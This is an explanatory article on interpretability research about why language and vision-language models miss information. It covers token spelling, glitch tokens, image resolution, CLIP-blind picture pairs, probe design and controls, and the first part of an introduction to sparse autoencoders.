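Language models are well known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but the tokenizer doesn't remove the information needed to count them. A model that receives the word as one or two tokens gets vocabulary positions instead of letters. Each token has a fixed spelling, so the tokens determine the letters completely, and "strawberry" and "strawbery" always arrive as different numbers. The model only has to learn how its vocabulary entries are spelled, but ordinary text rarely includes those spellings explicitly.

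Sato and Sasano (2026) investigated where models learn which letters a token contains in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* They trained small GPT-style models on altered text, then trained a probe to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contained a given letter. Half the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. They also matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter and a probe could exploit that.

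| Training text | Word-piece tokens | Whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each vocabulary item always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter randomised afresh | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Replacing words with fixed random strings preserves grammar and meaning, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look alike. The large drop suggests that models learn much of their spelling from the letters that related words share. The bottom row surprised Sato and Sasano, since a model should learn nothing about spelling from random letters. It did because the way the tokenizer splits words reveals some of their spelling. If the tokenizer merges "t" and "h" early, a token that ends in "t" will seldom come just before one that begins with "h" in the same word, and the model can learn from which pairs are rare. When Sato and Sasano replaced the tokens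 at random to destroy these patterns, a similar model fell to 50.1%.

In larger models, the first letter of a token is the easiest to recover from its embedding. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of five letters or more. Llama 3 spelled 94% of them perfectly, and Amber, the weakest, spelled 59%. Probes on the embeddings recovered the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of the models, but did steadily worse on later letters. They then probed each layer at the position where the model was about to write the next letter. Accuracy dipped in the middle layers, rose sharply at what they call a "breakthrough" layer, and later became almost perfect. In Llama 3, the breakthrough layer is a little under halfway through the model.

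They conclude that embeddings do not fully encode spelling and that later layers reconstruct it. Since the model receives only the token's identity, those layers must store the spelling in their weights. The near-perfect scores in the final layers are less informative, because a probe just before the output partly detects the letter the model is about to write.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated what a model encodes whenever it reads a word from what it encodes when asked about the word's spelling. They tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt only mentioned the word (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence.*), while another asked about its spelling (*The last letter of the word "cat" is*). They trained linear probes on the word's own tokens and on the last token of the prompt, and compared the probes with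 simple predictors based only on facts about the word, such as its length.

In all 16 models, probes could read the first letter, last letter and most frequent letter from the word's own tokens, even when the prompt did not ask about them. About 70% of this signal was already in the embeddings, and the signal did not grow reliably with model size. For word length, the probes did no better than the simple predictors when reading from the word's tokens, but they could read it clearly at the end of a question about length.

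Asking a question added a second signal at the end of the prompt. Unlike the first, it grew with model size, but only in the later layers. In the smallest model, the signal for the last letter was weaker at the end of the question than at the word itself (26 points above the simple predictors, compared with 31). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was stronger at the end of the question (43 compared with 34). About 70% of the effect for the last letter disappeared if the question was about another property of the word. Acharya and colleagues don't know whether the larger models compute something new at this stage, gather information from several tokens or convert it into a form that a linear probe can read.

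The two probing studies disagree on whether a linear probe can extract letters from embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui found that it could not and used a nonlinear probe, whereas the linear probes of Acharya and colleagues worked. One likely reason is that Acharya and colleagues tested on new words but not on new tokens. A probe that has learned that the token "ing" goes with a final "g" will get the last letter of an unfamiliar word right without extracting any spelling from the embedding. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which means the true share of spelling in the embeddings could be lower than 70%.

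A model can also uncover hidden letters by writing them down. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gave models a log of keystrokes, including backspaces, and asked for the final text. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 got none right. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, got 100% and 94% right. The reasoning models break words into single characters in their working, and then read each character as its own token. DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer on the two keystroke tasks, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3.

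### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A vocabulary can also contain entries that the model barely learned. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and on a different sample of text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's sample and almost absent from the model's gets its own token but very little training. People call these entries glitch tokens, because a model given one may produce garbled or unrelated text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

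Land and Bartolo found a way to detect them from the weights alone. In many models, an input embedding changes only when its token appears in the training text, apart from weight decay, a routine step that shrinks weights slightly throughout training. An embedding that rarely appears therefore stays small or drifts towards zero, and its length, *‖Eᵢ‖*, reveals it. Other models use the same vectors for input and output. Every training step then pushes down the score of every token that was not the right next one, which sends all the unused vectors in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some entries that they know to be unused, call the result *u*, and compute

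*Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)*

A value near zero means that token *i*'s vector points the same way as those of the unused entries. They then test each suspected token with prompts that would make a model repeat any normal token. The token fails if the model gives it a probability below 1%. In OLMo, a model with public training data, these measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. In the models they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed.

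The same token can be a blind spot in one model and not in another. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text. It had 200 confirmed glitch tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". The largest GPT-2 had 67, and that token was not among them. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer and the model from the same dataset, had only 10.

An under-trained token loses no input, because it has its own number and embedding. But most strings can be written in tokens in more than one way, and a model may represent the same thing well under another spelling. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". A model asked about this string described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when a space separated "fort" from "awesome".

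Tang and colleagues used this to repair glitch tokens without changing the model's weights. For each glitch token, they searched for sequences of ordinary tokens that spell the same string, tried the best candidates on test prompts, and replaced the glitch token with the one that worked best. The replacements fixed 85% of glitch tokens across ten models.

Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. They found that 12% to 20% of the entries in each vocabulary were glitches, but most of these are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's stricter sense. Cutting a token into smaller pieces makes spelling and counting easier, so success at those tasks after the split does not show that the model knew anything about the string beforehand.

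Their questions about what the tokens name are better evidence. Replacing the tokens with substitutes raised accuracy from 43.7% to 69.3% on five models. The weights had not changed, so the models must already have stored any fact they could now supply, and had only failed to retrieve it from the original token. For the questions they still got wrong, either the fact was missing or no substitute worked well enough. Some tokens, such as single bytes, have no substitute, and these made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

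A researcher who tested only the string "fortawesome" might well have concluded that the model had never learned about the icon library. A claim that a model lacks a concept should therefore rest on tests of several ways of writing it. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem has not gone away.

### What shrinking does to a picture

Resizing a photograph can erase the colour of a traffic light if the lamp covers too few pixels. Suppose a program replaces each block of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total) with a single pixel, averaging the block's colour values and rounding them to whole numbers. One block contains a distant traffic light. The housing is dark grey, with red, green and blue values of (60, 60, 60), and the lamp is pure red (255, 0, 0) or pure green (0, 255, 0).

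If the lamp covers one pixel, the block's red value is (1,023 × 60 + 255) / 1,024, or about 60.19, when the light is red. When the light is green, the red value is about 59.94, and both values round to 60.

| Pixels covered by the lamp | Block if the light is red | Block if the light is green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (60, 60, 60) | (60, 60, 60) |
| 2 | (60, 60, 60) | (60, 60, 60) |
| 3 | (61, 60, 60) | (60, 61, 60) |

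With one or two pixels, no model could recover the colour. With three, the photographs differ by one step out of 255, so there is strictly no input loss. But an encoder is unlikely to notice such a small difference, so the model will probably fail anyway. Comparing the arrays can distinguish these cases, but accuracy alone can't.

Higher resolution helps most where fine detail matters. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), reducing one encoder's input from 384 to 224 pixels a side cut the score for questions about documents from 24.6 to 15.7, and for text in photographs from 46.6 to 37.6. The score for recognizing whether named objects were present only fell from 90.0 to 89.4. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) reports a similar gap for another encoder, which scored 45.8 on text in photographs at 336 pixels and 37.3 at 224.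 The gap was about half as large when the questions included a machine-read transcript of the text, as one would expect if the letters had become too small to read. But a smaller image also gives the model fewer visual tokens (256 instead of 576 here), so lost pixels may not explain the whole difference.

### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

CLIP is an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and many vision-language models have used it. It summarises a whole picture in one vector. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of pictures that looked clearly different but had nearly the same CLIP vector. To detect the visual differences, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. They kept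 pairs that scored above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them "CLIP-blind pairs".

They wrote 300 simple questions about these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both pictures in a pair. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the vision-language models scored below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The problems fell into nine groups, including direction, counting, viewpoint and text.

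A model that cannot tell two pictures apart can score below chance on pairs. The 25% chance level assumes a separate guess for each picture, but such a model gives the same answer for both, so it gets one right and one wrong and never earns credit for the pair. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) reports this pattern in CLIP. When CLIP had to match pictures with captions that differed only in "left" and "right", it was correct on 49% of the pictures but on only 1.9% of the pairs.

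These vectors still differ slightly, so the missing details are not lost at the input. They reach the encoder but do not get into its summary in a usable form. Higher resolution doesn't help much. On a separate test for encoders that Tong and colleagues made from some of the pairs, CLIP scored 19.3% at 224 pixels and 20.0% at 336.

Details missing from CLIP's summary vector survive elsewhere in its encoder. CLIP also computes a vector for each patch of the picture, but its matching procedure ignores these. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, uses the same CLIP encoder with the same weights but passes all 576 patch vectors to its language model. It got 93.2% of the left-right caption pairs right. On the encoder test it scored 49.6%, against 20.7% for CLIP. To check whether the patch vectors were responsible, Li, Koh and Du trained one version of LLaVA with them and another with only the summary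 vector. The first got 68.9% of the left-right pairs right and the second 8.7%.

CLIP's blindness to left and right is therefore limited to its summary vector, as read by its matching procedure and by LLaVA's language model. A system that stores only this vector, as an image search engine might, has the same blind spot. Testing whether a complete vision-language model uses what the patches contain requires probes inside its language model.

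Training can improve the summary too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, connected CLIP to an image generator that redraws a picture from its summary vector. They froze the generator and adjusted the encoder until the redrawn pictures came closer to the originals. This increased the summary's usable information for that generator. CLIP's score on the encoder test rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, although the training used no captions. But on direction, its score fell from two pairs out of 15 to none.

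Newer encoders do better overall. Tong and colleagues measured 37.8% for SigLIP, a later encoder trained on pictures and captions. In the 2026 comparison of vision encoders, versions of its successor, SigLIP 2, take the top six places, while the original CLIP ranks 25th with one language model and 36th with another. At the same resolution of 224 pixels, one SigLIP 2 encoder scored 37.6 on text in photographs and CLIP scored 32.6. But this comparison uses general benchmarks, so it does not show how many of the blind pairs the newer encoders can separate.

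### When a whole sense is missing

Some systems remove an entire kind of information, such as tone of voice, before the input reaches the model. Many voice assistants transcribe speech and give the transcript to a language model. If a caller says "That's just great", the transcript is the same whether the tone is delighted or furious. Comparing the two transcripts is enough to prove that the language model cannot distinguish the two tones.

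Other systems give the model speech tokens. They cut a recording into short stretches and replace each with the number of the closest entry in a learned list of sounds. Which features of the speech survive depends on that list. If its designers built it only to tell words apart, a vowel may get the same number whether it is spoken cheerfully or angrily. Checking whether tone survives is harder with tokens than with a transcript, because two recordings of the same sentence nearly always differ in timing and background noise too, and those differences alone may change the tokens. A fairer test is to alter only the pitch of one recording and check whether any token changes.

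A model trained only on text has never received a colour, a sound or a smell. It can still learn a good deal about them from what people write, such as that tomatoes are red and that orange is close to red. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites work from 2021 that recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. So the model may represent red as a concept, including how it relates to other colours, even though it has no way to receive red light.

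Text can stand in for experience better in some subjects than in others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's conceptual knowledge with that of language models. Language alone seemed to be enough for areas such as emotion, but the models' knowledge about the senses and bodily movement was much poorer. *The Grounding Gap* cites a 2025 study that found the same pattern. It also reports experiments in which 21 language models listed properties of abstract concepts, and these differed consistently from the properties people gave. Many current models also take images, so a missing sense may not explain the difference.

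A text-only model cannot use this knowledge alone to determine whether a particular light is red now. If a driver types "What colour is the light in front of me?", the words are the same whether the light is red or green, so the model can only answer with whatever is likely in general. If the driver adds that the top lamp is lit, the model can work out that the light is red.

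## What probes find inside models that answer wrongly

Suppose a model receives different input values for a red light and a green light but calls both green. Researchers usually start looking for the fault by training a probe to predict the true colour from the model's activations. In vision-language models, probes often recover the right answer from the activations when the model has answered wrongly, but the result depends heavily on the task and the probe.

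### Training a probe

To find out whether a model encodes the colour of traffic lights, a researcher can:

1. Collect photographs of red and green lights in equal numbers and label each one.
2. Run every photograph through the model without changing its weights, and save the activations *h* at one place, such as the patches that show the lamp in layer 20.
3. Set some photographs aside for testing. All the photographs of one junction should go into the same group, or the probe could get test photographs right by recognising the junction.
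4. Train the probe on the rest. For a linear probe, this adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b* in its score, *w·h + b*.
5. Measure how often the probe is right on the photographs set aside.

The researcher usually repeats this for many layers. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, so the researcher should choose the layer using a third group of photographs.

How the examples are split between training and testing determines what a good probe score means. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the position of a coloured point on a chart with an 8 by 8 grid. They trained on 48 of the 64 positions and tested on the other 16. Every row and column appeared in training, but the test positions did not, so a probe that had only memorised positions would have failed.

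Many studies report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random photograph of a red light higher than a random photograph of a green one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### What a score has to beat

A probe with enough parameters can score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this, using parts of speech. They gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be a verb throughout. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

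Suppose a large probe gets 97% on the real tags and 90% on the random ones, while a linear probe gets 96% and 70%. The linear probe's selectivity is 26 points and the large probe's is 7, so the linear probe's score is better evidence that the activations encode grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective than larger ones of similar accuracy. They also found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on random representations, but were much more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe has used.

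Two objections make selectivity harder to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues note that the random task gives each word one fixed tag, whereas in real language "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best strategy for the random task is to memorise the tags of known words and guess the most common tag for new ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probes used activations from an untrained model. If the probe alone learned those tags, changing the model should have made no difference. A model might therefore get low selectivity because its activations identify words very clearly, which would not be a defect.

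A simpler control shuffles the true labels among the examples and trains the probe again. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a yes-or-no property, while probes trained on the true labels reached almost 100%. But a plain shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut, so it can't show whether the real probe relies on one. If most of the red lights were photographed at night, the real probe could use the darkness, and the shuffled probe would still score 50%.

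To fix this, the researcher shuffles the labels separately within the night photographs and within the day photographs. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use darkness to predict them, so any further advantage of the real probe must come from something else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this method to probes that predict success or failure from activations at different points in a model's written reasoning. Some points have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. All 50 probes still beat the control that shuffled labels within each position, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

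Another control runs the same probe on a network with random weights. The difference between the two scores shows what training has made easier to read from the activations. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, used this control to test whether vision training changes how a model processes text. They gave models Python code that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each the picture would contain. Probes on the models' activations predicted the counts better than probes on a random network did. But models with vision training did no better than the text-only models they came from, either in the probes or in their answers. Singh and colleagues then trained a model to reproduce, from the code alone, the activations it would have had if given the picture. After this training, which included no counting answers, the model counted better from the code.

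Finally, a researcher can remove the input. Questions often give away part of the answer, so a probe on a vision-language model may be using information from the question rather than the image. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) compares each probe's accuracy on cases that depend on the image with its accuracy on cases that don't. The two figures were 100% and 66% for questions where the model has to verify a property. They were 82% and 78% for an operation called "filter", so that probe relied mostly on the text. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) combines a shuffled-label baseline with five different alterations of the image for the same reason.

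### Shortcuts and misses

Even a carefully designed probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on diagrams of coloured nodes joined by arrows. One probe, meant to output the colour of node A, was almost perfect on certain patches because it had learned to report whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not the node there was A. The team added an equal number of diagrams with no node A, for which the right output was "absent". This removed the shortcut, because the probe then had to identify the node before reporting its colour.

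A probe can also succeed because the researcher solves part of the task for it. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) tested models on pairs of images. The first image has a mark on one squiggly shape, and the model must pick the identical shape from four options in the second. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time. A readout that compared the activations at the marked shape with those at each option was right 100% of the time, but the researcher gave it the shapes' locations, and the matching shapes were identical pixel for pixel. The readout was already near-perfect on the vision encoder's output, so its score mostly reflected information already in the picture. A fairer probe, which read only the activations at the position where the model gives its answer, scored 64%.

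Some of that remaining 23-point gap could have come from a bias in the output, such as a tendency to answer "A". To correct for this, Zhang adjusted the probabilities of the four letters using a fitted correction. The gap for Qwen3-VL-8B was still 21 points. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, on shapes with familiar names, the correction closed the gap, so the probe had found only information that was already in the output. When Zhang replaced both images with plain grey, the probes scored at most 31.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

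A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder was right about 50% of the time, while the smaller version of the full model was right 63% of the time and the larger version 74%. Without the image, the language model scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so the information the probe missed must have come through the encoder.

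Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for losing information about position. It may well lose some, but the model answered better than the probe, so the probe must have missed some of the information that was there. The probe read the average of all the patch activations, which makes it harder to tell which object was where. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot when the model answers better than the probe.

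When a linear probe reads a property poorly, trying a more powerful probe helps to check whether the model encodes the property nonlinearly. In *Refit the Probe*, a probe with a hidden layer did no better than a linear one on such a property (52.5% against 56.0% in one layer). This rules out some nonlinear codes, but not all.

### How many errors come from unused evidence?

Veikherman and colleagues tried to account for both kinds of probe error. They showed photographs to LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and asked them to choose an object's colour from 11 options, its material from 15 or its shape from 5. The photographs came from a collection of 6,074 in which people had outlined the objects and labelled their properties.

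Let *φ* be 1 if the model's activations contain enough evidence for the right answer, and 0 if they do not. Veikherman and colleagues want to know

*μ = P(φ = 1 | the model answered wrongly)*

*μ* is the share of errors in which the evidence was present but the model did not use it successfully. Nobody can observe *φ*, so the estimate uses a probe's result, *M*, in its place. *M* is 1 if the probe finds evidence for the right answer, and the simplest estimate of *μ* is the share of wrong answers for which *M* is 1.

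This split has no separate category for misrepresentation. If the model clearly but wrongly encodes a red lamp as "green", the probe will find no support for "red", and the error will count as missing evidence. If another part of the model also encodes "red", the same error may count as unused evidence. The two shares therefore do not quite correspond to unused encodings and blind spots.

The probe reads colours through the model's own vocabulary:

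1. It takes the visual tokens inside the outline of the traffic light. At every layer, it passes their activations through the model's output head, which normally produces a score for each word at the end of the computation. Applying the head early like this is called the logit lens.
2. It ranks the words by score and computes the fraction of rival colour words that come below "red". Each colour has four spellings, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, so there are 40 rivals. If the best-placed "red" beats 32 of them, the token scores 0.8.
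3. It averages the scores of the tokens inside the outline, which gives one number per layer.
4. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a verdict on whether the object is red.

A second probe tests whether the model's activations distinguish the traffic light from its surroundings, and *M* is 1 only if both probes succeed. In these models the visual tokens come before the question and cannot contain information from it, so the colour evidence must come from the image.

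This colour probe has very little to learn, since each example is one number per layer instead of thousands of activations. It also did better than an ordinary linear probe. In LLaVA its AUC was 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape, while the linear probe had 0.93, 0.94 and 0.83. Shape may be harder because a small patch of a table can show that it is red or wooden, but not that it is round. With the best object probe, the combined AUC was 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Because the probe reads through the vocabulary, it can miss a colour that the model encodes in a form unrelated to its colour words.

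#### The bounds

To allow for the probe's mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues edited the photographs in two ways that left the right answer unchanged. One edit blurred everything except the object, to make it stand out. The other added noise to the object, mild enough that a person could still identify its colour. They then made an assumption in two parts, which they call probe dominance:

- When the evidence is truly missing, the probe reports nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy photographs.
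- When the evidence is truly present, the probe finds it at least as often as it does on the highlighted photographs.

Let *d* be the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence in the original photograph, *d₊* the share after highlighting, and *d₋* the share after adding noise. The theorem is

*1 − (1 − d)/(1 − d₋) ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊*

Suppose the probe finds evidence in 70% of a model's errors, fails on 80% of them after the object is made less clear, and succeeds on 90% after highlighting. The evidence is truly missing in a share 1 − *μ* of the errors, and by the first assumption the probe fails on at least 80% of those. It fails on only 30% of all errors, so 0.80 × (1 − *μ*) is at most 0.30. Therefore 1 − *μ* is at most 37.5%, and *μ* is at least 62.5%.

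The upper bound comes from the second assumption, that the probe succeeds on at least 90% of the errors where the evidence is present. The probe succeeds on 70% of all errors, so 0.90 × *μ* is at most 0.70, and *μ* is at most 77.8%. The simple estimate of 70% lies between the two bounds.

Nobody can check this assumption without observing *φ*. It is plausible, because the probe should fail more often when the evidence is missing than when noise leaves some of it intact, but it could be false when objects have typical colours. Suppose a model recognises a banana but does not encode the colour of this particular one. The probe may still find "yellow", because the model associates the word with bananas. Noise would obscure the banana as well as its colour, which would weaken the association. The probe might then fail less often on missing evidence than on noisy photographs, and the lower bound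 would be too high.

#### What they found

The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors (lower bound 77.5%) and 70.0% of Qwen's (lower bound 61.0%). Highlighting the object barely increased the probe's success, so the upper bounds are not very informative.

The lower bounds depend on the assumption. If associations made the probe report evidence in half of the cases where there was none, the same formula would give lower bounds of about 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. These would still show that most of LLaVA's errors come from unused evidence, but would no longer show this for Qwen. Some of the errors may also be disagreements about names, since the scoring counts "beige" as white and "off white" as grey.

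Veikherman and colleagues also made the models attend more to the object. At every layer, they multiplied the attention weights from the question's words to the object's visual tokens by about 7.4, before the usual rescaling that makes all weights add up to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. It also made about 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

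The difference supports the diagnosis, because extra attention should help more when the visual tokens contain the evidence. However, about three quarters of the errors where the probe found evidence stayed wrong. The change also corrected 12% of the errors where the probe found none, even though it only affects how the question draws on the visual tokens and cannot add evidence to them. Some of these corrections must be lucky switches between a few options, and in the others the probe probably missed evidence that was there.

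Evidence is also easier to find for colour, material and shape, because each belongs to a single object with a known outline. Veikherman and colleagues say that counting and relations between objects would need a different probe. For questions that also require knowledge, such as who made a car, their split does not isolate what the model has encoded from the image.

### Dog breeds, arrows and data points

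Other tasks also show large gaps between probes and answers. Chandhok and colleagues compared the two for LLaVA-1.5 on several basic skills:

| Task | Guessing | Probe on the vision encoder | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6% | 96.8% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 6.6% | 91.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 6.6% | 92.2% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 81.0% |

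The researchers shuffled the labels as a control to check that such scores did not come from the probe's own learning. The information also survived the conversion into visual tokens, where a probe still got 88.7% of the dogs right. But a probe on the language model's final output got only 25.9%. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dogs from 31% to only 49%.

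LLaVA may answer wrongly about dog breeds because it doesn't know what they look like, even though a probe can easily use the encoder's activations to tell them apart. The encoder clearly separates a beagle from a basset hound, but the probe needed labelled photographs to learn which name goes with each group of activations. LLaVA may never have learned those links. Only 0.17% of the data that trained its language model to work with images concerned dog breeds.

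Yoshida and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B which way an arrow pointed between nodes A and B, and it was right 53.9% of the time, barely above chance. It did much better on the arrow's colour (80.6%) and on whether there was an arrow at all (81.2%). Yet linear probes could read the arrow's direction from inside the model at above-chance accuracy. The signal was weak in single patches of the vision encoder and clearer in the language model, at the words of the question that name the two nodes. The model seems to gather information about an arrow only once the question specifies which arrow matters. Realistic flowcharts gave a similar pattern.

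Accuracy above chance is a low standard, though. For the image patches, Yoshida and colleagues report the best patch in each test set, and if enough of the hundreds of patches are near 50%, the best one will beat 50% by luck alone. A probe can also beat chance without reading the direction reliably. The study shows that the models had some information about the arrows' direction, but not that they had enough to answer most questions correctly.

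Tartaglini and colleagues got a much stronger result with scatter plots. Probes on the vision encoders of three models read the coordinates of every point with 100% accuracy. But when the models were asked to list the coordinates, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded, where LLaVA-OneVision's was also about 20%. Given the correct coordinates, both models did substantially better at tasks such as finding distances and averages. The encoder had the positions and the language model could do much of the arithmetic, so the weak point was the step between them.

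Supplying coordinates worsened the models' performance on tasks that depend on the overall pattern, such as judging the correlation among up to 128 points. Training the models on 100,000 examples of both kinds of task raised their accuracy to between 78% and 86%. Even when an encoder represents the position of every point, training the rest of the model to use that information may not be easy.

### Where the probe reads

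The same information can be present in one part of a model and missing from another. In Tartaglini's study, the coordinates became much harder to read when they entered LLaVA-OneVision's language model, and stayed so. They remained fairly easy to read in InternVL3, which was also the model that listed them almost perfectly. As Tartaglini and colleagues note, a linear probe's failure shows only that the information is not linearly readable.

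Zhaoning Zhang found that the same model loses information at different places depending on the task. When the task was to match identical squiggles, the result of the comparison reached the position where the model gives its answer, but the output didn't use it. When the task was to match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the left ears of two cats, Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 43.8% of questions, and a probe at the answer position did no better, at 43.3%. A readout from the visual tokens scored 16 points higher than that probe, so a researcher who probed only the answer position might have wrongly concluded that the model had no more information. In two other models the difference was 14 and 26 points.

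So the visual tokens contained the correspondences, but the model's answers did not reflect them. Zhang traced the comparison to a small set of attention heads that connect the second image to the first. Training only those heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on this task by 25 to 28 points without any change to the vision encoder.

The best place to probe also depends on the type of failure. Vo and colleagues predicted failures on questions about pictured people and places. Activations at the visual tokens were the most useful for predicting whether the model would recognise the subject, while activations at the prompt were better for predicting whether its answer would be right. When the model recognised the subject, neither gave more than a weak signal of whether it had failed to recall the fact or had never learned it.

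Probe results also depend on the layer. Veikherman and colleagues found that Qwen's evidence about material was strong in the early layers, while its evidence about colour rose sharply near the end. Someone who probed only one layer could therefore conclude that the model represents wood but not red.

### What the probe has to recover

In some studies, the probe's task is easier than the model's. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that the model was asked about, and selected 83 pictures for which this hardly changed the output of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On these pictures, probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clear with 72% to 79% accuracy, but blurring changed the models' preferred answers on only 2% to 11% of them.

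Zhang measures the disconnect by subtracting the second figure from the first, which gives a gap of 66 to 71 points. This overstates the disconnect, because random guessing would be right half the time and still produce a gap of 39 to 48 points. Detecting a blur is also different from encoding the answer. An encoder might register that a traffic light is blurred without encoding its colour, and a model can reasonably keep the same answer if the object is still recognisable.

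The same experiment gives some evidence of real gaps in the encoders. On pictures where the blur changed the output, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time. On the 83 pictures where the blur seemed to have no effect on the output, the encoders' signal was also weaker, so the language model may not be the only source of error.

A complete answer is harder to recover than any of its parts. If an object has eight colours and a probe gets the count of each one right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, it will get all eight counts right only 43% of the time. We could therefore conclude either that the model encodes the colours well or that it usually lacks the complete answer, depending on which figure we use.

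When shown pictures of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked how many blocks of each colour it has, people get every count right 93% of the time, compared with 7% for the best vision-language model. Probes on 14 frozen vision encoders can recover broad quantities, such as the total number of blocks, but they recover all the colour counts for at most 3.5% of the objects, so all the encoders seem to share a serious blind spot.

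But those probes read averaged patches and had only 100 objects for training and testing combined. A probe that can weight patches differently and trains on 800 other objects recovers the full counts for 62% of the objects from the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B. At the input to the language model, it recovers them for 65%, while the model itself answers correctly for 3%. So most of the apparent gap in the encoder was measurement failure. The probe's score was still rising with the number of training objects, so the remaining 35% may be partly measurement failure too.

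## What sparse autoencoders miss, and what their dead units mean

Unlike a probe, which can look only for a concept that a researcher has already chosen and labelled, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then work out what each entry responds to, and the largest dictionaries have produced millions of candidate concepts. A dictionary can still miss concepts that the model represents, so the lack of an entry for X does not show that the model has no representation of X.

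### How the dictionary works

Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent. Latent *i* has a direction *dᵢ* in activation space, a list of encoder weights *wᵢ* and a constant *cᵢ*. Given an activation *h*, the encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the directions in those amounts:

*zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)*

*ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ*

The vector *b* is the same for every input. Because of the ReLU, a latent is either silent or active by some positive amount. Training minimises the average of

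*‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most latents silent, and *λ* sets its weight.

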